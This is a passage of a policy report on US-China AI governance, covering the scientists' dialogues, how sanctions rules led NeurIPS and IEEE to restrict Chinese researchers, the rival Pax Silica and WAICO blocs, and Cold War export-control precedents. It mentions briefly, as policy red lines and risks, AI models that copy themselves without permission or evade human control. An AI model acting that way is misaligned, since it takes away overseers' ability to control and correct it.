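Little of this work has visibly reached policy, as Li concedes. The glossary defines some terms more precisely than either government does, but there is no procedure for passing its definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American body that writes technical guidance on AI. In September 2026, eight months after the glossary's latest update, the White House and Beijing used different names for the technology when they announced their AI dialogue. The difference was a political choice by the White House that better definitions could hardly have prevented.

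Neither government has said publicly which incidents should trigger a warning through the new channel. A model that copies itself without permission would be an obvious candidate, and scientists from both countries had agreed on a red line against this two and a half years earlier.

Li finds different obstacles in the two capitals. In Washington, the people who attend the dialogues seldom brief Congress, and those who do brief it mostly come from institutes concerned with competition and defence. Chinese participants are closer to their government. The China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which several leading institutions founded in February 2025, includes two agencies with direct government ties. Its members can more easily get officials in Beijing to listen, but their Western colleagues have to wonder whether these members are giving a scientist's opinion or the government's.

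Ideas sometimes reach government through people rather than documents. Li's best example of a route from research to policy is Jade Leung, formerly of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, who became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. She joined the British government, however, not the American or Chinese one.

Li also expected that the two governments might reach no framework for cooperation on AI during the Trump administration, but they agreed on one within months. US officials attributed the effort to shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, so the dialogues probably did not produce the agreement. The dialogues may matter more now that officials have to write the procedures, because the experts who compiled the glossary have already spent years working on what each side means by its terms.

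## How sanctions law reaches conferences and standards bodies

Conferences and standards bodies publish their rules, whereas a scientist who quietly drops a Chinese co-author rarely has to give a reason. In 2019 and 2026, several of these organisations restricted Chinese participants and cited US law. In the two best-known cases, the organisers found within days that the law did not require the restrictions.

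### What the law forbids and what it exempts

Once BIS has put an organisation on the Entity List, sending it American know-how can require a licence even if other Chinese organisations could receive it without one. But the regulations exempt published information, and they treat a manuscript as published once its author sends it to editors, reviewers or conference organisers intending to make it public. They also exempt basic research whose results the scientists are free to publish. An American may therefore present a paper to Huawei engineers at an open conference, or send it to a Huawei reviewer, but would need a licence to give the same engineers unpublished design notes.

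Sanctions on parties on the SDN list cover services as well as goods, and reviewing a paper could count as a service. Congress exempted "informational materials" from most sanctions in 1988, but the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the list, at first ruled that American journals still needed permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. OFAC reversed that ruling in 2004, which allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to continue reviewing and copyediting papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. According to a summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), substantially rewriting a sanctioned party's paper, or co-writing one with that party, could still be a prohibited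 service.

Lawyers often advise their clients to stay well inside these boundaries. A civil fine can exceed $370,000 for each violation, and OFAC can impose one on an organisation that did not know it was breaking the rules. A large conference loses almost nothing by refusing one paper. Most of the loss falls on the author and the field, whom the conference's lawyers do not represent. If the organisers valued the paper at $1,000, refusing it would be cheaper whenever the chance of a $370,000 fine was above about 0.3%.

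Checking authors against the lists is also difficult. The Transmitter reports that the AI conference NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025. Some authors may work for subsidiaries that are not named on any list, or hold posts at two institutions. These difficulties make a broad rule much easier to apply than a correct one.

### NeurIPS, 23–27 March 2026

On 23 March the California-based NeurIPS Foundation published the handbook for its December conference in Sydney. The foundation said it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, and linked to an OFAC search tool so that authors could check whether the rule applied to them.

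The mistake was the link to OFAC's search tool, which covers several lists, including one of Chinese companies with alleged military ties whose shares Americans may not trade. Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii are on that list. It restricts investment and does not apply to reviewing papers, but an author from Huawei who followed the link would have found the company's name and concluded that NeurIPS had banned it. Baptista reports for Reuters that the conference had previously excluded only organisations on the SDN list and that Huawei had sponsored it in the past.

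The China Computer Federation (CCF) responded on 25 March by asking all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, Guangming Daily reported. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences unless the organisers corrected the rule. Chinese universities use the list when they decide on promotions, so removal could have affected Chinese submissions for years. By the next day, two researchers at Tencent had declined senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin.

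Also on Thursday, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The Chinese Association of Automation also joined the boycott, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, announced in protest that she would not review for NeurIPS that year.

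On Friday 27 March, CAST said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding trips to NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer count papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. Later that day, NeurIPS withdrew the broad rule and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said that it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations.

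The protest probably sped up the correction, since the foundation thanked researchers for raising the problem. It is less clear that the threat of a Chinese boycott was decisive, because the foundation had confused two lists and had good reason to fix the error once anyone pointed it out.

Few people seem to have understood which lists the ban covered. Tang described the original ban as covering only the SDN list, and Caixin's summary wrongly put Huawei on that list. The Star named Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University among the sanctioned institutions, but both are on the Entity List, which OFAC's tool does not search. Scientists at these universities who relied on such reports therefore had reason to fear a ban that did not apply to them.

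The corrected rule is probably still stricter than the law. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* prohibits providing "services" to organisations on the SDN list, and counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. OFAC exempted ordinary peer review and copyediting in 2004. That ruling concerned countries under embargo, but the exemption Congress created also applies to most of the programmes that put organisations on the SDN list. The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. Yasser Roudi, a physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter he wanted to know whether the organisers had ever asked OFAC for an exemption.

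The remaining restriction matters much less for China than the original one. Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873, but many are traders and shipping companies that do not write machine learning papers.

### Whether Chinese researchers returned

The Wire China reported in April that, even after the apology, CAST still would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at earlier conferences said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. National scientific bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the events more competitive.

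The CCF's threat was conditional on NeurIPS keeping the rule, and the CCF does not seem to have carried it out. *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University web page, lists NeurIPS in the CCF's top category and gives 6 May as the deadline for 2026 papers. The page is undated, so it may predate the dispute. CAST still recognises the influence of a NeurIPS paper if a Chinese scientific society has evaluated it, which gives scientists a way around CAST's own decision.

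Chinese scientists took part in the conference, which opened in Sydney on 6 December. Its organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was due to give an invited talk. He is the first person employed by a university or research institute in mainland China to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). These are prominent people, though, and a doctoral student whose department follows CAST's rules might have decided against taking part.

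The number of Chinese papers the conference lost, if any, is still unknown. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) counted 7,896 papers in the main track, 49% more than the 5,290 in 2025, but did not sort them by country. Growth on this scale makes a complete Chinese withdrawal very unlikely. If Chinese institutions had supplied 40% of the 2025 papers and none in 2026, the rest of the world would have had to produce two and a half times as many papers as before. But losing one Chinese paper in ten would hardly have changed the total.

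A comparison with ICML, another leading AI conference, would give a better answer. ICML took submissions in January 2026, before the dispute, and NeurIPS took them in May. If China's share of accepted papers fell at NeurIPS between 2025 and 2026 but held steady at ICML, the dispute would be the most likely cause.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese scientists do not simply follow official rankings. The CCF recently downgraded IJCAI, an older AI conference, yet China supplied more than 4,000 submissions in 2026, over 60% of the total, according to NetEase's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). But many authors may have submitted before they heard of the downgrade. Large conferences take papers long before they meet, and the article dates the debate about the downgrade to the few months before the conference met in August.

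The same article describes a visa problem unrelated to sanctions. China had 669 people registered for IJCAI, more than any other country, but far fewer seemed to be in the hall in Bremen. A conference official said the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many visas. Low Chinese attendance in Sydney would therefore be weak evidence of a boycott, and a count of papers would be much better evidence.

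### IEEE and Huawei's reviewers in 2019

NeurIPS repeated a mistake that IEEE had made seven years earlier in response to a different list. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Later that month, IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or handle manuscripts, though they could still submit papers, attend conferences and remain members. IEEE was concerned that sending unpublished technical work to Huawei employees for review might count as an export.

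The CCF suspended its work with IEEE's communications society, and a professor at Peking University resigned from IEEE editorial boards in protest. IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the rules required and announced on 2 June, a few days after the restriction became public, that Huawei employees could review and edit again.

The Star attributes the reversal to opposition from Chinese academics, while IEEE attributed it to the department's answer. Both probably mattered, since the protest gave IEEE a reason to ask quickly and its lawyers could rely on the answer. NeurIPS could have corrected its mistake by reading OFAC's lists more carefully, but IEEE was unsure about a legal question that only the government could settle.

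The legal repair was nearly complete, and IEEE remained an important publisher of Chinese research. But the CCF used much the same methods in 2026, more quickly and with CAST's support. Chinese scientific bodies had learned that an American organisation could exclude their members overnight. The Wire China reports the same worry after NeurIPS reversed its decision. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the 2026 organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

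### Standards committees after Huawei's listing

The problem was harder to fix for standards work because much of that work happens before anything is public. Engineers from competing companies exchange drafts, explain why a design fails, and settle disputes in small groups. The exemption for published information clearly covers a finished standard, but it was much less clear whether it covered an American engineer's remark to a Huawei engineer at a closed committee meeting.

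Within days of the listing, several industry bodies restricted Huawei's participation. They included the Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, and both soon restored Huawei's participation. The effect on American companies lasted longer. Some told their engineers to avoid technical discussions with Huawei or to say nothing in them, while Huawei kept attending and remained free to speak.

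AI standards were exposed to the same problem. The main international committee on them, SC 42, belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and the committee's chairman was a senior director at Huawei when BIS listed the company.

BIS published advice in August 2019, but companies still found the position uncertain. It then issued three rules:

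- In June 2020 it let Americans share less sensitive technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates, without a licence, in order to develop standards in recognised organisations. "Less sensitive" meant technology that BIS did not control for any specific reason, or controlled only under its anti-terrorism rules.
- In September 2022 it extended the exemption to every organisation on the Entity List. The new version covered software as well as technology, including some encryption, and applied to work on any voluntary standard that the participants meant to publish.
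- In July 2024 it revised the definition of standards work again, after companies had commented on the earlier version.

None of these rules is limited to one field, and they cover most AI standards because a committee that defines terms or describes how a company should manage its models' risks seldom needs closely controlled technology. But the 2020 rule named only Huawei. BIS had listed SenseTime, Megvii and the speech-recognition company iFlytek in October 2019, and an American who wanted to discuss an unpublished draft with their engineers had no exemption for almost three years. For AI, the delay before the 2022 rule may have done more harm than the better-known dispute over Huawei.

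The standards exemption also does not cover unpublished know-how about advanced AI chip designs, the technology that would matter most for verification, because those designs are under stricter controls. American and Chinese engineers could discuss general requirements for how a chip should prove its location or record its use, but explaining to a listed company how to build such a feature into an advanced processor would probably need a licence.

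There is little evidence that American participation recovered. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, welcomed the 2020 rule and said that the earlier confusion had sidelined its members in some discussions, which suggests that the rule removed a real obstacle. But BIS had to widen the exemption in 2022 and revise it again in 2024, so some companies evidently remained cautious. Nobody appears to have published a count of American contributions to the affected committees before the listing, during the uncertainty and after each rule, though one would be fairly easy to make because many committees record attendance and the source of each proposal.

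### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

On 25 March 2025 BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and dozens of other Chinese organisations on the Entity List. BIS alleged that BAAI had tried to obtain American technology to support China's military modernisation. BAAI, a non-profit research institute, said the decision had no factual basis. A year earlier it had helped host the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from both countries agreed on their five red lines.

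The dialogues continued after the listing, with a meeting in Shanghai four months later hosted by other Chinese institutions. The organisers may have avoided BAAI because of the listing, but they had also changed cities and local partners before. Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading participants, was on the programme of BAAI's annual conference in June 2025. There is no public record of a joint safety project that ended because of the listing.

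This is consistent with the law, which requires no licence for talking to a listed institute about published research. An American laboratory could still have decided not to share a new safety test with BAAI, and would have had no reason to announce that decision. The listing would also have a greater effect under the National Science Foundation's new policy, which would bar American scientists from using its grants for joint papers with BAAI.

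BIS also listed the AI company Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025. Zhipu had signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul the previous May, making it one of the few Chinese developers to have made a public promise of this kind. The company could still keep its promise, and Americans could still read what it published. But an American developer that privately discussed an unreleased model's dangerous ability with Zhipu would now face a legal risk.

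### What an exemption can repair

Exemptions work best where the law was the only obstacle. IEEE's reviewers returned because both they and the journals had wanted them to keep reviewing. A standards engineer whose employer had told her to keep quiet could speak again once the company's lawyers had read the new rule. In such cases, a clear government statement takes little effort and restores most of the participation that a restriction stopped.

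A later correction undoes less of the harm. The first standards exemption came 13 months after Huawei's listing, and committees do not reopen every decision they made in the meantime. IEEE's mistake lasted a few days, so there was less to undo. This suggests that BIS could prevent much of the harm by publishing the exemption on the same day as the listing, as it could have done in 2019.

A sanctions exemption cannot reverse a Chinese response. CAST kept its policy after NeurIPS withdrew the rule that had provoked it, and a better Chinese conference would keep attracting papers whatever American lawyers decided. Some of the shift toward Chinese conferences would have happened anyway, because Beijing already wanted China to depend less on foreign institutions, but the dispute gave supporters of that aim a good example to use.

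The exemptions also fit some safety work badly, because those for research and standards both require an intention to publish. A definition of a dangerous ability easily meets that condition, but a test set for biological misuse does not, because it is too hazardous to publish. If a Chinese institute is on the Entity List, an American who wants to share such a test with it privately will probably need a licence, even if both governments would benefit. BIS could write a narrow exemption for confidential safety testing, but it would have to decide which tests reveal more about building a capable model than about making one safe.

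## Global frameworks and rival organisations

Governments have also tried to agree on AI safety in much larger groups, through summit declarations, UN resolutions and new international organisations. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Three years later, each leads its own international grouping, and neither signed the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

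If the chip contest caused this split, the two governments should have endorsed fewer of the same texts as Washington tightened its controls, and more after it relaxed them.

### Who joined what

| Date | Text or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Military AI summit in The Hague, call to action | Joined | Joined |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joined | Joined |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Led | Co-sponsored |
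| May 2024 | Seoul summit, ministerial statement | Joined | Did not join |
| Jul 2024 | UN resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Sep 2024 | Military AI summit in Seoul, blueprint | Joined | Did not join |
| Nov 2024 | International network of AI safety institutes | Founding member | Not a member |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Did not join | Joined |
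| Aug 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Passed without a vote | Passed without a vote |
| Feb 2026 | Military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain | Did not join | Did not join |
| Feb 2026 | UN vote to appoint the panel's members | Against | For |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Joined | Joined |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | Did not join | Did not join |

Under President Biden, the United States joined all seven items from 2023 and 2024, while BIS kept extending the chip controls. Under President Trump, it has joined at most two of six. One of these passed without a vote, and the other, the New Delhi declaration, offered only voluntary measures. Yet Washington relaxed its chip policy several times during this period. China's record hardly changed. It joined four of the first seven items and four of the last six.

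For the United States, this is the opposite of what the chip explanation predicts. The American turn away from global texts clearly followed the change of president more closely than it followed chip policy. But thirteen items of very unequal weight can't settle the matter, and a new president changes many policies at once.

China's choices don't follow the timing of the chip rules either. It signed the Paris statement about four weeks after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared, but did not join the Seoul statement in May 2024, seven months after the most recent broad chip rule. It has supported every UN item in the table but only four of the nine others, which fits the preference for the United Nations that Beijing stated in Geneva.

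The chip contest may have mattered more to the network of AI safety institutes, whose members test models together. The American institute and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, which would have found it awkward to examine advanced models alongside Chinese officials while denying China chips. But according to Werbach, China had no equivalent body until 2025, so it had no obvious candidate for membership when the network began. Werbach also says the institutes have since narrowed their work to cybersecurity and alignment. In December 2025 the members removed the word "safety" from the network's name.

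### What Washington objects to

The Trump administration has given similar reasons for each of its refusals. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He appealed instead to national sovereignty. He repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where the United States joined a voluntary declaration.

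In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. The day before, Xi had asked Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

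The objection extends even to the UN's scientific panel. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, the panel's 40 experts review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and report once a year to the Global Dialogue, a meeting open to all governments. They may not prescribe policy or examine military uses. Two of the experts are American and two are Chinese. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel promised an assessment without undue optimism or pessimism.

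The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February 2026, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay voted the same way, while 117 countries, including most American allies, voted in favour. The panel can't stop a company from training a model and imposed no burden on American developers, so Washington was objecting to the UN having a role at all.

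At the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition of countries that make or supply what AI needs. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were the first to sign its declaration with Washington. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. By August the members included Chile, which has large reserves of copper and lithium, and Kazakhstan, according to Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026).

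Its purpose is to build supply chains for minerals, chips, data centres and models that do not depend on China. Voronoi describes the offer as "privileged access" to chips, minerals and computing power. The declaration is a non-binding political statement and does not guarantee anyone chips. Its signatories agree to look for joint projects and investments, and to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from control by "countries of concern".

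Pax Silica is therefore part of decoupling, and its security aims concern who owns and supplies the technology. It does not ask members to test models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. Its members could use it for safety work, since they include most of the countries whose cooperation an inspector would need to count advanced chips, but they have not yet done so.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

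China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. The Next Web lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that WAICO had 38 members by 19 August.

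Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO rests on a treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The treaty still needs domestic approval in each country. China was the first of the 38 countries to approve it, through the Standing Committee of its legislature on 6 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report for European standards bodies, notes that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing.

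Safety is part of the organisation's official goal, which Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. Xi's promises to developing countries were more practical still. They included 5,000 training places, centres for applying AI, and an AI weather system for 30 countries, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026).

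None of these descriptions mentions a duty to test powerful models or warn other members of an incident. Harmonised standards could eventually include such tests, which would make WAICO more useful for safety than Pax Silica. But support for open-source AI can also make AI less safe, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them if someone later finds a dangerous ability. WAICO's effect on safety therefore depends heavily on whether its standards set conditions for releasing a model. If it writes safety tests without American participation, developers may also have to satisfy two sets of tests.

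UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not treat WAICO as a rival to the UN. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 governance initiative. He also told the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

### Would free trade in chips change the American position?

*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports a Chinese research institute's version of the claim that the restrictions caused the split. It contrasts an open, multilateral path that China leads through WAICO with an American one based on export controls, small exclusive groups and technology blocs. On this view, Washington avoids global institutions because they would hinder its effort to hold China back.

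Governments can reject a global text for reasons unrelated to chips. The United States has no serious chip dispute with France, which buys American chips with little difficulty, yet it signed neither the statement of the French summit in 2025 nor the Paris Call in 2026. Britain, which also buys American chips with little difficulty, declined the 2025 statement too, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

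The timing also suggests that the chip dispute was not behind the American refusals, since easing chip restrictions should have softened them at least a little. Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in July 2025, and Kratsios rejected global governance at the UN two months later. The US eased its policy on the more powerful H200 in January 2026 and voted against the UN panel the following month.

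Defenders of the claim can reply that officials do not always give their real reasons, and that "sovereignty" may be a polite way of saying that Washington will not accept rules that help China. But Werbach's account explains both policies better. In his account, the administration as a whole shared the aim that David Sacks favoured, which was to win the AI race by getting the world to use American technology. That aim is a reason to sell more chips, including some to Chinese customers, and to see global rules as an obstacle.

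The Trump administration would probably stay out of binding global rules even without the chip restrictions, so the restrictions have reduced American participation very little since 2025. They may have reduced it more under Biden, when Washington was willing to join. But the two countries did compromise in July 2024, when the United States co-sponsored China's resolution on AI capacity, which called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". The phrase referred indirectly to Beijing's complaint about technology restrictions, and Washington could accept it because it required no change in the chip rules.

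The restrictions better explain why the two groupings exist in their present form. Pax Silica exists to organise supply chains without China. WAICO can appeal to governments that fear Washington will one day restrict their access too. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had given them reason for that fear, because it would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy.

China proposed WAICO five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so WAICO is unlikely to have begun as a response to the American coalition, although Xiao writes that some people in US policy circles see it as one. India's World traces the plan back further, to China's 2023 governance initiative and a 2024 programme to train developing countries in AI. Pax Silica may, however, have helped China to recruit members. The Next Web notes that no country formally announced that it would join during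 the year after the proposal, and the 29 signatures came seven months after Pax Silica began.

The American retreat from international bodies probably helped China as well, and China would have had this opening regardless of the chip rules. *Two Symphonies, One World*, from the newsletter foreignaffairsinfo, summarises Arindrajit Basu's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, which found that the US AI Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies but sets out no diplomatic agenda of its own. The newsletter adds that budget and staff cuts have weakened the State Department's cyber diplomacy offices.

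### What the two countries' documents have in common

Governments that refuse to join the same organisation may still want similar things from AI developers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* tested this by comparing 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. The documents included laws, official standards, policy papers, and reports from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Tencent and Alibaba. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

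They read each document line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or AI governance method each discussed. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They called overlap "strong" when most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" when there were also important differences, and "weak" when most of the evidence pointed to different views.

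| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
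| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

Chinese and American documents agree most broadly on ordinary product safety. They differ more in how they treat dangerous capabilities. Both mention chemical and biological weapons, but a Chinese standards committee added these to an AI safety standard in 2024 and removed them from a later draft. A Chinese government-linked institute tests models for information about hazardous chemicals and classes it as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents assess the risk by how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find online. Models that copy themselves or evade human control also come up far more often in American documents than in Chinese ones.

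The United States and China overlap weakly on five approaches to AI governance. One of these, "controls on inputs", means limits on the sale or use of data and computing power, and is the closest to the chip dispute. The other four, which include liability, have little to do with chips, so the two countries would disagree about much of AI governance even if they had no quarrel over hardware. However, in documents collected in April 2024, eighteen months after the first broad chip controls, they agreed at least moderately on seven of eight risks.

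That agreement may since have shrunk. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers acknowledge this, but found that approaches in areas such as technical standards had earlier carried over from one president to the next. They did not measure how consistently different people would sort the same passages. The comparison is good evidence that the chip controls had not stopped the two countries from worrying about similar risks by 2024, but much weaker evidence of what they would agree on now.

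The US and Chinese governments both said that they wanted to work with other countries on governing AI, but in terms so general that the researchers could not tell whether they meant the same thing. This vagueness helps to explain why broad declarations are much easier to reach than rules.

### Countries that deal with both

Many governments want the benefits of both groupings without offending the US or China, according to the Associated Press' *Countries caught between US, China-led AI blocs* (2026). Kazakhstan has joined both. Voronoi estimates that about ninety countries have chosen a side. Its August map shows Vietnam as uncommitted, although Vietnam had signed the WAICO agreement four weeks earlier. Signing may commit a country to very little while Pax Silica's declaration is not binding and WAICO is not fully running.

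Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that states are managing their dependencies instead of choosing a side. A country might buy American chips, sell minerals to both powers and adopt legal standards from a third source. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, thinks the technology itself makes this possible. Governments can restrict hardware supply chains, but software still crosses borders easily, so complete separation is impossible. For example, a ministry in Jakarta can run a Chinese open model on Nvidia chips.

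Washington's recent chip licensing makes that choice harder, and it does not depend on which organisation a country has joined. The November 2026 rule brought new licence requirements for Indonesia and Brazil, which helped to found WAICO, but also for Singapore, one of Pax Silica's first signatories. Joining the American coalition therefore does not secure unrestricted access to American chips. An undecided government could conclude that membership brings little protection, or that it should do more to prevent chip diversion and so win an exemption.

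The shortage also affects AI safety because safety tests need computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation, along with training and running models, among the uses that suffer when a country lacks leading chips. A country with few chips would have to rely on tests by the developer or a foreign institute. A middle-sized country can still do more than rely on others' tests. Singapore, for example, belongs to the network of safety institutes and has hosted scientists from both the United States and China.

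### Proposals for a wider agreement

Three proposals in November 2026 tried to bring more countries together. The Paris Call, published on 9 November, had the support of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Washington and Beijing had agreed on their own channel for incident alerts less than seven weeks earlier, so neither can have objected to such alerts in principle. Both may prefer to exchange them directly.

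On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His proposal comes closest to what Beijing says it wants, but Kratsios rejected almost exactly this approach. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade Washington.

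A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it while it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The G20 has two advantages over the UN: the United States and China are both members, and an agreement there would not give a UN body authority over American companies.

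The New Delhi declaration suggests that the United States and China could both sign the compact if it stayed voluntary. Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, since Trump and Xi have already endorsed it for some military decisions. Disclosure and independent checks will be harder, because neither government signed the Paris Call, which included much the same requests in very mild terms.

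## What happened in nuclear, space and climate cooperation

The official AI talks provide too few cases to establish how Beijing usually responds to a new chip rule. There is a longer record in nuclear weapons, space and climate policy of rivals restricting technology while facing dangers that neither side could manage alone.

### Embargoes and arms control with Moscow

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. According to *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023), every export needed unanimous approval. The committee lasted until 1994, and in those 45 years Washington and Moscow agreed to stop nuclear tests everywhere except underground (1963), to limit missile defences and long-range missiles (1972), and to destroy their medium-range missiles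 (1987).

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. RAND adds that earlier contact between the two countries helped, and that a lack of such contact with China impeded similar sharing.

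This record supports insulation, but US policy did not always keep trade and security apart. According to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991), the Nixon administration preferred to relax export controls selectively, as leverage over Soviet behaviour.

Computers are the closest precedent to AI chips. The historian Mario Daniels tells their story in *Safeguarding Détente*, reprinted by DAAD (2024), the German Academic Exchange Service. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union built 800 computers in 1970, while American companies built 16,000. The West embargoed computer sales to Moscow until 1971, when Nixon let a British company supply a Soviet physics institute on condition that Britain enforced safeguards. These became general policy for large machines in 1974. They varied from sale to sale, but the main ones were:

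- Western specialists could inspect the computer where it stood, every month for the largest machines.
- The operator recorded all computations and gave the records to the US embassy, for American intelligence to analyse.
- The seller had to reduce the machine's power if it exceeded what the stated purpose required.
- The contract limited the stock of spare parts, so the computer would eventually break down if the West stopped supplying them.

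Moscow accepted these inspections 15 years before it let foreign nuclear inspectors into the country. Daniels explains that Moscow badly wanted the computers and could not make any as good. This case is the best historical support for trading chips for access. But the Soviet Union allowed monitoring only of machines it had bought, and did not accept limits on those it built. China also needs foreign hardware less than the Soviet Union did, as its few orders for the H200 suggest.

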